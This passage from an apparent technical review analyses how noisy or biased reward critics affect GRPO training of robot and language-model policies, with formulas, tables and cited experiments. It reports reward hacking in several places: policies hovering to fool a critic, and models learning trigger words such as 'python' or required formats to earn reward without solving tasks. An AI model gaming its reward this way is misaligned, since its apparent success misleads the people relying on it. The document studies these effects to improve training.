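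Sudhakar and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because their test only involves picking the image that shows more progress. Over a long gap, the direction of change is usually obvious, but the amount may be quite uncertain. A reward has to reflect the amount, since GRPO must distinguish a rollout at 60% from one at 70% even when both have clearly made progress.

The policy also changes during training and may reach states that the critic has never seen, as happened with the policy that learned to push a can instead of lifting it. Sudhakar and colleagues argue that failures differ from policy to policy, so they collect them from the policy that the critic will evaluate. On six tasks outside its training data, such as opening doors and turning a sink spout, their critic's accuracy was 74.0%. The drop from 93.6% reflects new tasks as well as new behavior. Their critic only selects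 among the policy's proposed movements and leaves the policy unchanged. In online reinforcement learning, failures collected at the start become less representative with every update, and an accuracy test before training can't detect errors on states the policy hasn't reached yet.

### VLAC's own accuracy figures

Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC themselves on eight data sets. Of these, only Bridge and DROID had been used in its training. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on five of the eight. VOC is for the videos played forward, and VROC is for the same videos played backward. The fourth column is the share of steps in the forward video that VLAC scored as moving away from the goal.

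| Data set | VOC | VROC | Steps scored negative | VOC with one demonstration | VROC with one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RH20T | 0.17 | 0.34 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Dobb-E | 0.47 | 0.55 | 34% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| EgoDex | 0.05 | 0.48 | 48% | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| RoboFAC, successes | 0.76 | 0.59 | 14% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| RoboFAC, failures | 0.30 | −0.06 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.47 |

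The ordering is nearly perfect on Bridge but much weaker on unfamiliar material such as Dobb-E, which has an unusual gripper and shows only the gripper's view, and EgoDex, which shows human hands. When given no demonstration, VLAC scored almost half the steps in EgoDex as backward, although people were performing the tasks normally.

The gap between results on forward and reversed video is some evidence of systematic error. If a critic always reversed its score when the two images were swapped, VOC and VROC would usually be close. On EgoDex they are 0.05 and 0.48, which suggests a bias toward negative scores. This bias hurts results on forward video and helps them on reversed video. The version trained without the large set of human videos had the opposite bias, so the choice of training data can apparently reverse it.

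The VOC-F1 gap on RoboFAC, 0.89 for successes against 0.44 for failures, is harder to interpret because a failed video can get a low value for two reasons. The critic may have correctly lowered its scores as the robot lost progress, or its scores may have become erratic because the images were unfamiliar. VOC-F1 can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't show whether the critic scores failures well. The gap also doesn't provide a cut-off for success that works across tasks. With one demonstration, VOC-F1 on EgoDex is only 0.56, closer to RoboFAC's failures than to its successes, although EgoDex's videos are ordinary human demonstrations.

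### When the best ordering isn't the best success detection

Feng and colleagues ran two tests comparing ProcVLM with other reward models. One measures only ordering. The models scored short windows of up to 16 frames, covering about a second, from simulated tasks that ProcVLM hadn't trained on. Each window was a separate query, so the models couldn't use its place in the video. ProcVLM had a VOC of 0.73, a newer 4-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine's critic had 0.72, and Robometer, which also learns from comparisons between whole attempts, had 0.53. Robo-Dopamine's critic is designed to use an earlier image for comparison, but they gave it a blank one, which they acknowledge may have lowered its score. The 0.01 difference is therefore not evidence that ProcVLM orders images better.

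Their other test used RoboFAC's videos of physical robots and measured success detection separately, using the last window of each video. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no judgments and about 0 for guessing. If successes and failures are equally common and the model misjudges both equally often, an MCC of 0.55 means the model is wrong about 22% of the time, and 0.67 means about 17%.

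| Model | VOC on successes | MCC for success detection |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, 8 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| ProcVLM | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Robometer | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| ProcVLM, one successful demonstration per task | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ProcVLM, with failed demonstrations as well | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Without demonstrations, Robo-Dopamine's critic was by far the best at ordering but third at detecting success, while ProcVLM was third at ordering but best at detecting success. This mismatch may come partly from the fixed success threshold that Feng and colleagues applied to both models' progress scores. They also checked whether each model's progress score peaked where the attempt started to go wrong. Robo-Dopamine's peak was off by 23% of the video's length on average and ProcVLM's by 20%, so both could keep rewarding a robot well after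 its mistake, or stop too early.

Fine-tuning ProcVLM on one successful demonstration per task helped far more than adding one failure of each type, which raised the MCC only from 0.79 to 0.81. Sudhakar and colleagues found a large benefit from failures, but they used many failures from the policy being tested and asked about differences visible within seconds, whereas Feng and colleagues gave ProcVLM only a handful and asked only how the attempt ended.

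## What does a noisy reward do to the policy being trained?

A critic's error affects the policy only through the advantages. GRPO computes them by subtracting the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can remove a large error or magnify a tiny one. Which of these happens depends mostly on whether the error is random and whether it affects every rollout in the group or only some.

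### Random errors in a graded reward

Suppose rollout $i$ has made true progress $r_i$, and the critic scores it at $R_i = r_i + e_i$. The error $e_i$ is random, averages zero and doesn't depend on $r_i$. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true progress within the group and $n$ the standard deviation of the errors. The variances of independent quantities add, so the observed rewards in a large group have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{s^2+n^2}$. The advantage is then

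$$A_i \approx \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}+\frac{e_i-\bar e}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}$$

Without noise, the advantage would be $(r_i-\bar r)/s$. Noise multiplies this useful part by $s/\sqrt{s^2+n^2}$, which is 0.71 if the noise $n$ is as large as the true spread $s$ and 0.45 if it is twice as large. The rest of the advantage is pure noise, and its typical size rises as the useful part shrinks because GRPO always scales the advantages to the same overall size.

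The four rollouts from the first section have progress of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a spread of about 0.27. If the critic's errors have the same spread, the part of the best rollout's advantage that reflects true progress falls from 1.30 to 0.92. If the errors are also normally distributed, the critic scores the third rollout above the fourth about 30% of the time. These mistakes largely cancel over many updates, so they mainly slow learning down.

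Critic noise can cause a strong update even when all the rollouts are equally good. Suppose all four have reached 50%, and the critic scores them at 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The standard deviation is only 0.007, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update is as strong as if the rollouts really differed, although the critic was never off by more than one percentage point. An oracle would have given four identical rewards and caused no update.

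This problem can grow during training because the rollouts become more alike as the policy improves, leaving smaller differences for the critic to detect. A critic whose scatter stays at 0.05 preserves 98% of the useful signal when the true spread is 0.25, but only 51% when the spread has shrunk to 0.03.

One remedy is Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) works mostly with this variant. In the example above, its advantages would be −0.01, 0, 0 and +0.01, so the random update would be very weak. The drawback is that the strength of every update now depends on the scale of the critic's scores.

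### Random flips of a yes-or-no reward

When the reward is only 0 or 1, an error is a flip. Suppose a verifier, the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Failures then earn 0.1 on average and successes earn 0.8. The difference is

$$J = 1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate} = 1-0.1-0.2=0.7$$

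Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. When $J$ is 0, successes and failures receive the same average reward, as happens if the verifier accepts 80% of attempts regardless of the outcome. When $J$ is below 0, failures receive more reward on average than successes, so training pushes the policy toward failure.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how this difference affects advantages in GRPO. The expected gap between the advantage of a success and that of a failure is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Flips reduce $J$ and usually increase $\sigma$. The table applies the formula to the 10% and 20% error rates.

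| True success rate | Gap with an oracle | Gap with flips | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.26 | 23% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.73 | 17% |

The loss is greatest for policies that almost always fail or almost always succeed. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 rollouts contain 10 successes. The verifier rewards 8 of them, along with 99 of the 990 failures. More than 90% of rewards go to failures, although the average update still favors success.

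Rad and colleagues then simplify the policy to a choice between good and bad answers and track the share of bad answers through training. When $J$ is positive, this share always shrinks toward zero. They summarize the effect of $J$ as "rate, not fate", because a lower positive $J$ slows the decline but doesn't change the endpoint.

That result holds only when training has no KL penalty, a common term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. With the penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back to the start. Flips weaken only the push, so training settles closer to the original policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, flips make the final success rate strictly lower than it would be with clean rewards, however long training continues.

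### What happened when researchers injected errors

The controlled tests of these predictions come from language models, where a rollout is one written answer. Researchers can check each answer automatically and then flip a chosen share of the verdicts. Rad and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems in groups of eight answers, running each setting five times for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. They then tested the trained models on 594 other problems with the unaltered checker. The model solved about 12.8% of these before training.

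| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. At $J=0.7$, the model made 73% of the gain it made with clean rewards. All the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether noisy training would eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is surprisingly complete for a value so close to zero. They suspect that part of it came from answers that grew too long and got cut off, which counted as failures and may have lowered $J$ further.

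The two settings with $J=0.3$ gave different results, and $J/\sigma$ may explain why. At a success rate of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. False positives add many rewards to a group that should have few, which increases $\sigma$. Above a 50% success rate, false negatives do more harm. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formula for the last stage of training, but these models were still far from that stage, and the formula predicts faster convergence without false negatives, which is the opposite of what they observed.

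In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied which verdicts flip together. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed, with a deduction for badly formatted answers. The table shows the best score on 90 held-out problems at a flip rate of 10%.

| What one flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
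|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping all the rewards in a group together did less damage than flipping them individually, although the average reward for a given answer is the same in all four noisy settings. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, so at 20% it keeps its sign and 60% of its size. If every answer in a group fails, flipping the whole group still gives zero advantages, because all eight rewards remain equal.

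Individual flips are more disruptive. If all eight answers fail and one verdict flips, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. At a 10% flip rate, 57% of groups contain at least one flip. Small scoring errors cause the same problem when rollouts are equally good.

With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B stayed within one percentage point of the clean result up to a 20% flip rate and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These figures are averages of a few runs, and at 20% the 95% interval for the change ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran each experiment only once, and the two verifiers differ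 in both the number and the kind of errors they make.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on school mathematics. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from clean rewards. With 30% flipped, and on a different set of test questions, the figures were 61% and 83%. Flips reduce the average advantage gap between successful and failed rollouts. At a 50% success rate, 10% flips in both directions reduce it from 2 to 1.6. Hou argues that GRPO's normalization removes the average effect of flips exactly, leaving only some extra variance. That would be true if flips multiplied every reward by the same number, but they change which rollouts receive 0 and which receive 1.

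The same noise did much more harm when Hou used the verifier to pick the best of 32 answers. At a 10% flip rate, selection kept only 57% of its possible benefit. Training averages over many scores, but selection depends on the top one, so a single false positive can be selected. A critic that chooses among candidate movements, like the one Sudhakar and colleagues built, may therefore need to be more accurate than one that only supplies rewards.

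### Systematic errors

If a critic's average error depends on what the robot does, GRPO optimizes the wrong thing. With true progress $r$ and systematic error $b$, the policy is trained to increase $r+b$. It will prefer a worse behavior $y$ to a better behavior $x$ whenever

$$b(y)-b(x) > r(x)-r(y)$$

In the basket task, suppose the critic scores a carton hanging above the basket at 0.90, when the true progress is 75%, and scores a completed placement at only 0.85 because the arm blocks the view. If half the rollouts in a group hover and half place the carton, hovering gets an advantage of +1 and placing gets −1. The scores differ by only 0.05, but normalization produces the same advantages as it would for a large difference. More rollouts would make the estimate of this difference more precise but would not correct it.

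If the completed placements score 0.95 instead, the order and the signs of the advantages are correct, but the gap between the two behaviors is 0.05 instead of the true 0.25, which leaves less room for random errors. With a scatter of 0.05, the useful share of the signal falls from 93% to 45%.

Systematic errors can also change $J$ during training. For example, a verifier might reject 20% of successes, accept every hovering attempt and reject every other failure. At first, 40% of attempts succeed, 10% hover and 50% fail in other ways. The false-positive rate is one in six, so $J$ is 0.63. But a hovering attempt earns a reward of 1, while a success earns only 0.8 on average, so training favors hovering. If hovering attempts rise to 50% and other failures fall to 10%, the false-positive rate reaches 83% and $J$ drops to −0.03, even though the verifier hasn't changed. "Rate, not fate" assumes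 that all failures are equally likely to earn a false reward, but this verifier rewards only the hovering ones.

In Hou's experiments, one reward checked only whether an answer had the required format, not whether it was correct. The model learned to produce the format 97% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 18.3% to only 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, compared with 44.4% under the true reward.

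Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. In one of those studies, Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. When they rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger phrase that earned the reward only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it.

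Some systematic errors do little harm because the policy cannot trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

### Can we correct the reward?

If the two error rates are known, we can reconstruct the true reward on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the *backward correction*:

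$$\hat R=\frac{\tilde R-\text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the observed reward. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for a true success (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14) and 0 for a true failure.

Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which requires only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 20%, the correction gives the actions in a rollout a weight of +0.2 when the observed reward is 1 and −0.8 when it is 0. These weights average zero for true successes and, with a false-positive rate of 10%, −0.7 for true failures, so on average the policy learns by moving away from failures.

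Neither correction has any effect in standard GRPO, because each one multiplies the reward by a constant and adds another, and normalization cancels both constants. For example, rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 become −0.14, −0.14, 1.29 and 1.29, but the advantages are still −1, −1, +1 and +1. Cai and colleagues avoid this by dividing by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either use Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of the true spread, which they get by subtracting the variance that the flips add.

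These changes restore the strength of the signal, but they don't separate false rewards from correct ones. Suppose one rollout in eight gets a reward. That rollout's advantage is about 2.6 under ordinary GRPO and about 4.9 with the estimated true spread. The rollout gets the larger update whether it was a success or a false positive.

When rewards are flipped at random, the uncorrected update for each task still points in the right direction on average, because $J/\sigma$ is positive. With Dr. GRPO and fixed error rates, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as weakening the penalty would. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant factor can be read as a change to the learning rate or to the balance between reward and penalty.

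El Mansouri and colleagues tested their correction on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 69.4% to 71.2%, while clean rewards gave 74.3%. For Llama-3.2-1B, it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% from clean rewards. A correction can't contain more information than the true reward, so the clean run was probably not well tuned. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularization.

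Another of their results suggests how much accuracy varies between runs. They tried the simple correction with standard GRPO, using two existing reward models as verifiers. Normalization cancels this correction, so it should have changed nothing, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The drop more likely reflects chance differences between runs, although they take it as confirmation that the simple correction is insufficient. The full correction's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are smaller than that drop.

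Cai and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of noise, in which the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with 20% false positives throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on uncorrected rewards. It averaged 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The corrected runs also replaced the group's standard deviation with a fixed scale, which may explain part of this large improvement. A run with uncorrected rewards and the same fixed scale would separate the two effects.

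In a test with a real rule-based checker, a small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. The forward correction then raised the same model's average from 31.6% to 33.7%.

Neither correction removes systematic error. Cai and colleagues show that if the verifier's mistakes depend on something about the rollout besides its correctness, the update contains an extra term, the covariance between those mistakes and the actions the policy took. This term remains even when the overall error rates are known. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the forward correction failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true noise rates.

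### How much noise is too much?

Published findings on how much reward noise a policy can tolerate range from quite a lot to very little. Besides Plesner and colleagues' results, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, 30% false positives and 40% false negatives lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 27.4 points on the same benchmark.

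Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the noise and the training setup. Wrong labels that follow a model's own mistakes do more lasting damage than random flips. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, so the theory predicts a lower endpoint. They also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues used clipping and no KL penalty.

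The effect of noise also depends on the model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, completely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Random rewards have a $J$ of 0, so they should not have produced any systematic improvement. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping or to the strength of the model. Of the 46 reviewed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how much noise other models can tolerate.

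Researchers also disagree about whether to minimize false positives or maximize $J$. The formula for the advantage gap partly answers this for random errors. At a given $J$, false positives do more harm than false negatives while the policy mostly fails, and less once it mostly succeeds. If the policy can learn to trigger false positives, they are more dangerous than false negatives at any stage.

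### Which assumptions fail for a progress critic?

The flip experiments assume that a verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. A progress critic's errors also depend on the scene, so the same hovering gripper can mislead it in every rollout and every training step. Plesner and colleagues' whole-group flips also affect all the rollouts together, but they are drawn anew each time the problem comes up, so one pass might reverse the rewards and the next leave them intact. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

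GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which cancels any error that shifts every score in the group equally. In the formula for graded rewards, $n$ should therefore include only the errors that differ between rollouts in the same group. A small error that affects only the rollouts that hover can do more harm than a large error shared by every rollout in the group.

Errors in graded scores between 0 and 1 also can't average to zero near the ends of the scale, because a completed task can only score too low and an attempt that has achieved nothing can only score too high. Even random errors with purely visual causes therefore become partly systematic and reduce the difference between the scores of the best and worst rollouts.

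We also can't assume that the error rates stay constant. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a robot policy also changes during training, so a $J$ measured on the first day may not apply a week later.

The corrections would also be hard to transfer. They are designed for rewards of 0 and 1, so El Mansouri and colleagues first had to convert their reward models' continuous scores to that form. They then estimated the error rates from about 1,500 labeled examples, half of them correct and half deliberately corrupted. By their bound, this left the estimate of $J$ uncertain by roughly 18% to 24%. For a robot, somebody would have to label the outcomes of physical attempts without an oracle, and repeat the estimate as the policy changed.

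## Why can a success threshold on a noisy score fail to help, and when does one work?

A success threshold turns a progress score into a reward of 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.8, a rollout that the critic scores at 0.83 earns 1, and one scored at 0.78 earns 0. The threshold can replace a simulator's success signal without changes to the rest of the training software, but the policy barely improved when Bai and colleagues tried it.

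They started with OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA model trained by imitation on 50 demonstrations of each task. They then applied Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, SimpleVLA-RL, but replaced the simulator's success signal with a thresholded score from their progress critic, VLAC. The success rate on LIBERO-Long rose from 85.8% to 87.7%. Their full method, which keeps the score graded, reached 94.4%. The table shows results for all four task suites in the LIBERO benchmark.

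| LIBERO suite | Imitation only | Thresholded progress | Full EVOLVE-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Object | 90.1% | 90.5% | 97.4% |
| Goal | 89.8% | 92.3% | 95.8% |
| Long | 85.8% | 87.7% | 94.4% |
| Average | 89.2% | 91.2% | 95.8% |

The middle column comes from the paper's "SimpleVLA†" row. No caption explains the dagger, but the row is almost certainly the threshold variant, because its LIBERO-Long figure matches the 87.7% that the text reports for that variant.

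Each suite has ten tasks with 50 trials per task, so a success rate rests on about 500 attempts. The standard error of the difference between 85.8% and 87.7% is then about 2.1 percentage points, and a gain of 1.9 points could easily be luck. (With exactly 500 attempts, every success rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, so the 87.7% probably averages several evaluations. With 1,000 attempts per figure, the standard error would still be 1.5 points.)

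Other results on the same tasks vary by similar amounts. Li and colleagues measured their one-demonstration policy at 17.3% on LIBERO-Long, and Bai and colleagues measured the released checkpoint at 15.1%. In *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), policies trained with PPO on these ten tasks averaged 76.2% at one checkpoint and 74.2% at the next.

The gain from thresholded progress averages 2.0 points over all four suites, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the reward probably helped a little. That standard error covers only chance variation in the evaluation, and a second training run with the same settings might end at a different success rate.

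### A simulator's yes-or-no reward works well

A reward with only two values works well when it comes from a simulator, as it did for Li and colleagues, so having only two values can't be the whole problem. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained a single OpenVLA-OFT policy on 130 LIBERO tasks, using GRPO and the simulator's success signal. The policy's average success rate rose from 42.1% to 98.1%, and its rate on LIBERO-Long rose from 11.9% to 93.6%. Another policy in the paper improved from 10.2% to 96.1% on a RoboTwin task of hitting a block with a hammer.

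These policies started out much weaker than the one in the threshold test, so they had more room to improve. Li and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both used the same one-demonstration checkpoint, which allows a fairer comparison. Starting from that checkpoint, the policy reached 37.1% on LIBERO-Long with the full EVOLVE-VLA method and its graded rewards, and 91.7% with the simulator's yes-or-no reward. The two teams may have trained for different lengths of time, but that is unlikely to explain a 55-point gap. The policy evidently learned far more from a reward with two accurate values than from a graded reward with large errors.

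Accuracy also matters for deciding which groups of rollouts to learn from. Zang and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, discard groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. In one of Zang and colleagues' setups, training without this filter collapsed after about 400 steps, and the filter largely prevented the collapse. The filter made much less difference in two other setups. When an oracle judges success, every group that passes the filter contains both real successes and real failures.

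A noisy threshold makes the filter keep groups it should drop. At an 85.8% success rate, about 29% of groups of eight contain only successes, and a filter that used the true outcomes would drop them all. If the critic misses 30% of successes, 94% of these groups will appear to contain both successes and failures and so pass the filter. The policy then learns to avoid what it did in the successes the critic missed.

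### What noise does to a cut-off

A made-up example can distinguish the damage done by the critic's errors from the damage done by the cut-off. Suppose successful rollouts score 0.8 on average and failed ones 0.6, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.7, 69% of successes and 31% of failures earn a reward. The difference between these rates, $J$, is 0.38. With a cut-off of 0.9, only 31% of successes and 7% of failures earn a reward, and $J$ falls to 0.24. The stricter cut-off prevents most false positives but also rejects 69% of successes.

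The effect on GRPO depends on the gap in average advantage between successes and failures. For a yes-or-no reward, this gap is $J/\sigma$. For the graded score, it is the difference between the average scores of successes and failures, 0.2, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. The table shows the gap in large groups for policies with different success rates.

| Reward | 10% success | 50% success | 86% success |
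|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| Graded score | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Cut-off at 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Cut-off at 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

At a 50% success rate, the critic's inaccuracy reduces the gap from 2.00 to 0.89. A threshold reduces it further, to 0.77 with the best cut-off (0.7) or 0.62 with a badly placed one (0.9). Even with the badly placed cut-off, the critic's inaccuracy causes about 80% of the total loss. For an equally reliable update, the graded score needs roughly five times as many rollouts as the oracle. The cut-off at 0.7 needs about 1.4 times as many as the graded score, and the cut-off at 0.9 about twice as many.

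This example somewhat understates the value of the graded score, because it treats all variation among failures as noise. In practice, some of that variation reflects real progress, which a threshold would also discard.

The best cut-off depends on how often the policy succeeds. When 90% of attempts fail, false positives are the main danger, and the strict cut-off does best. But when 86% succeed, as in the LIBERO-Long test, it does worst because most of the attempts it rejects are successes. At that success rate, a cut-off of 0.9 would give a reward of 0 to 73% of attempts, more than four in five of them successful. A cut-off that suits the start of training may therefore become too strict as the policy improves.

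A single cut-off is also hard to choose for several tasks. If successful rollouts average 0.8 on one task and 0.6 on another, a cut-off of 0.7 is lenient for the first and strict for the second. Graded scores don't have this problem under GRPO, which only compares rollouts of the same task.

### What an F-score of 0.04 implies

Bai and colleagues tested their simplest progress estimate, VLAC's comparison of the first and latest images, on 100 successful and 100 failed rollouts. Its F-score was 0.04. An F-score rates yes-or-no judgments from 0 to 1:

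$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

With success as the positive class, $TP$ is the number of successes the critic accepts, $FP$ is the number of failures it accepts, and $FN$ is the number of successes it rejects. Accepting all 200 rollouts would give an F-score of 0.67, so 0.04 is very low.

The paper doesn't state the cut-off or say whether "yes" means success, so what follows is an inference. With 100 successes, $F=2\,TP/(100+TP+FP)$, which rounds to 0.04 only if the critic recognized two successes and accepted at most 12 failures, recognized three successes and accepted 31 to 68 failures, or recognized four successes and accepted at least 74 failures. The last two cases are implausible because the critic would have to accept failures far more often than successes. In all three cases, it recognized at most four of the 100 successes, and $J$ was at most 0.02.

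If the training reward had used the same score and cut-off, the policy would have had almost nothing to learn from. If the policy succeeds 85.8% of the time and the critic accepts 2% of successes and no failures, about 87% of groups of eight rollouts would contain only zero rewards and produce no update. If the critic also accepts 12% of failures, about 76% of groups would produce no update. Discarding these groups and sampling again, as Li and colleagues do, would fill the batch, but it would take nearly eight times as many rollouts when the critic accepts no failures.

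The F-score could also refer to failures, with "yes" meaning that the critic detected a failure. The critic would then accept almost every failure, and $J$ would again be at most 0.02. Under either reading, the thresholded reward would carry almost no information about success.

But a low F-score doesn't mean the underlying scores are useless. Suppose we lower all the critic's scores in the made-up example by 0.4, so that successes average 0.4 and failures 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.8, the critic accepts 2.3% of successes and 0.1% of failures, which gives an F-score of 0.04. Before the shift, with a cut-off of 0.7, the F-score was 0.69. The graded scores are as informative as before, and GRPO would compute the same advantages from them. So an F-score at one cut-off isn't enough to determine whether the critic is bad at judging rollouts or the cut-off is in the wrong place.

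### When the threshold also ends the rollout

EVOLVE-VLA checks the critic's score against a threshold many times during a rollout, and any of these checks can stop the rollout by mistake. Bai and colleagues list 32 critic calls for their method, apparently per rollout. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 28% of the rollouts that never completed the task would be stopped early. Errors on neighboring images are related, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%. If the policy usually completes the task, most of the interrupted attempts would otherwise have succeeded. Testing a critic only on final images would miss these false alarms.

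Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the stop after a real success. The arm may then keep moving and knock the tin out of the basket. Even if it doesn't, the training update includes movements that had nothing to do with completing the task. Zang and colleagues left everything after the simulator registered success out of the update, which improved GRPO training on LIBERO-Goal but made no clear difference in ManiSkill, another simulator. A critic that detects only a few percent of successes would almost never stop a rollout at the right time.

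### Did the threshold cause the poor result?

Bai and colleagues argue that the threshold did poorly because it discarded the information in the graded score, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they used the graded two-image score as the reward, without a threshold, the policy reached 88.3% success on LIBERO-Long, only 0.6 points (standard error about 2.1) more than with the thresholded reward. Neither result is clearly above the starting rate of 85.8%, so the two-image score may be too inaccurate for these long tasks, with or without a threshold.

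Other changes produced larger gains. Accumulating the critic's scores over the rollout raised the success rate to 91.3%, and training on gradually longer rollouts raised it to 94.4%. If Bai and colleagues thresholded the two-image score, the threshold accounts for only 0.6 points of the 6.7-point gain from 87.7% to 94.4%.

However, the paper doesn't make clear which score was thresholded, because it refers only to "our progress estimator". One table also labels the 91.3% run "Vanilla Critic", which elsewhere means the two-image score, while the text attributes that run to the accumulated score. If the accumulated score was thresholded, removing the threshold added 3.6 points, a little under two standard errors. Thresholding each score in its own run, with everything else identical to the graded runs, would settle the question.

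### Evidence in favor of a threshold

In an earlier study, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained agents with PPO in three games and found that a yes-or-no reward often worked better than a graded one. The games were Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires long sequences of correct moves; and a Minigrid task in which the agent must visit objects in several rooms in a set order.

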